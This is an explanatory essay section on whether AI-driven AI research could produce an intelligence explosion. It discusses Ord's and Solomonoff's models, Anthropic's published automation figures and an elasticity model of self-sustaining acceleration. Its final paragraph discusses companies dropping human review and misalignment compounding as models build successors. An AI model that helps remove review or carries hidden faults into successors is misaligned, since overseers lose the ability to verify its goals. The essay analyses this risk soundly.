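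Capability can grow past every limit by a finite date only if the improvement steps take a finite total time and their gains add up without limit. If the steps take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total time is infinite, so there is no such date, even if each step multiplies capability enormously. If they take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and adding a fixed amount of capability at each step is enough.

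Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are making faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take 46.5 months in total, but the sixth takes a full month, so after four years the computers are 64 times their original speed. Their speed then doubles every month, growing by a factor of about 4,000 a year, which is still fast but never becomes infinite.

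In Ord's examples of improvement loops, redesigning a scaffold takes seconds, improving a model's basic training takes months, and replacing the present method of printing chips takes decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the other parts improve too. The scaffold searches that levelled off with a frozen model fit this expectation.

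Ord thinks it plausible that progress would start at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortens each round, settle into a much faster exponential when the rounds can't get any shorter, and then level off near some limit. For most of this time, progress would not climb vertically. Ord doesn't find this reassuring, because even the old trajectory at ten times the speed would give society a decade of progress to deal with every year.

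### What the laboratories report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic has published several, though outsiders cannot check most of them.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1× | 8×, second quarter of 2026 |
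| Speed-up of a small model's training code | About 3×, May 2025 | About 52×, April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

These figures do not measure the speed of AI progress. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and pointed out that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. It also faulted the report for overlooking that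 AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

The last row comes from an index that grades work by how much of it AI does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, Claude does large pieces of work under close direction. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least this lower level, but none was fully autonomous. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages.

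The share of research work that Claude leads differs from the resulting speed-up. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time and everything else went at its old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, since the work it leads still takes time.

Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in about a week of work. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

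Claude's judgement about what to try next is less impressive. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course and asked models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 per cent of the time.

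Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, because people could spend their time setting directions, which is only a few per cent of the work. If that share is 5 per cent, research could become at most 20 times faster. That would be an enormous gain, but the limit would stay fixed unless Claude also took over some of the direction-setting. Anthropic thinks it may, and says that most progress comes from trying things and fixing what breaks, which Claude already does well.

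OpenAI's figures show heavy use of AI in research too. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Researchers presumably find the agents worth the money, but the chart measures only spending, so it doesn't show how much faster they make discoveries.

How much AI can achieve depends largely on how much room for improvement is left. Anthropic cautions that the 52-fold speed-up in the table depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a METR test in which much less room was left. Programmers had already sped up the training of a small language model 33-fold in 82 steps, or about 4 per cent a step. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain had taken people roughly 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that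 failed, though it considered this figure very uncertain. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then started from a version close to the record and made only small contributions.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, more robots will clear those branches sooner but won't pick the rest. A better robot can reach higher, and how much each new model adds to the harvest depends on how much higher it reaches and how many apples are there.

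*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that outsiders' information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. It concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out from the available figures whether the loop is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating if all outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

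Their loop has three links. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(algorithms' response to effort) × (capability's response to algorithms) × (effort's response to capability) > 1

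In industries such as agriculture and semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI differs because AI systems can do some of the research.

For the first link, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the second they use 6.5, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The third must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

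They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it has grown by about 9 per cent for each point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

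On these figures, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. A lasting 1 per cent rise in research effort would eventually lead to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 per cent. Feedback of this strength makes progress considerably faster, but each gain is smaller than the last, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns.

Different assumptions could easily reverse this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and if productivity has only doubled, the gain is about 4 per cent a point. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over 16 points. If productivity rose by only 14 per cent over the first eight and 3.5-fold over the last eight, the total would be the same, but the recent gain would be about 17 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower.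 They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With their other values unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below even the 9 per cent average.

Two METR staff members who co-wrote the paper call the calculation "very loose" in a note for the organisation. METR (2026) lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

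Computing power is one of the more plausible bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If better AI researchers still need as many experiments, the supply of chips will limit progress. Nobody knows how far skill can substitute for experiments, and an attempt to estimate this from company data was inconclusive. Better models also bring in money to buy more chips, which creates another feedback loop, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower.

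Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Models could rapidly get better at optimising training code, and at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. They might improve much less at tasks whose results are hard to score. Ord adds that a measurement above or below the threshold is only weak evidence about what happens later, because the loop can strengthen or weaken.

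### Self-observation or ordinary research

Very little of this work seems to require a model to observe itself. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. To speed up the small model's training code, it repeatedly edited the code and timed the result. The agents working on weak supervisors were studying other models. An equally good programmer with the same files could have done all of this without knowing anything about Claude's network.

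Ord treats a system editing its own files and a system building an entirely new one as the same process. That makes sense for predicting an explosion, because a successor that is better at research can improve the next one either way. But only the first is the kind of self-modification the friend's objection was about. A newly trained successor has different parameters, so even a perfect account of the old network might be a poor guide to the new one.

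A company could test how much self-knowledge contributes by giving similar research tasks to its own model and to another company's model that is equally good at research in general. Both would have access to the same code, logs and training records. If they did equally well at improving the first company's next model, self-knowledge would be adding nothing. Anthropic's published figures for its models' share of code and research don't separate self-knowledge from general research knowledge.

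A company and its models together form a system that observes itself piece by piece, by reading its code and the records of its training runs, much as the profiler did with the customer search. This partial observation is useful and doesn't depend on introspection. Anthropic estimates that if Claude had reviewed every past change to the company's code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

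Knowledge of the successor may matter more when human review is the remaining bottleneck. A company might be tempted to drop review, which would remove the bottleneck without giving anyone a better reason to trust the result. Without review, faults could pass from one generation to the next, because partial knowledge can improve a successor's ability without showing that its goals are intact. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.
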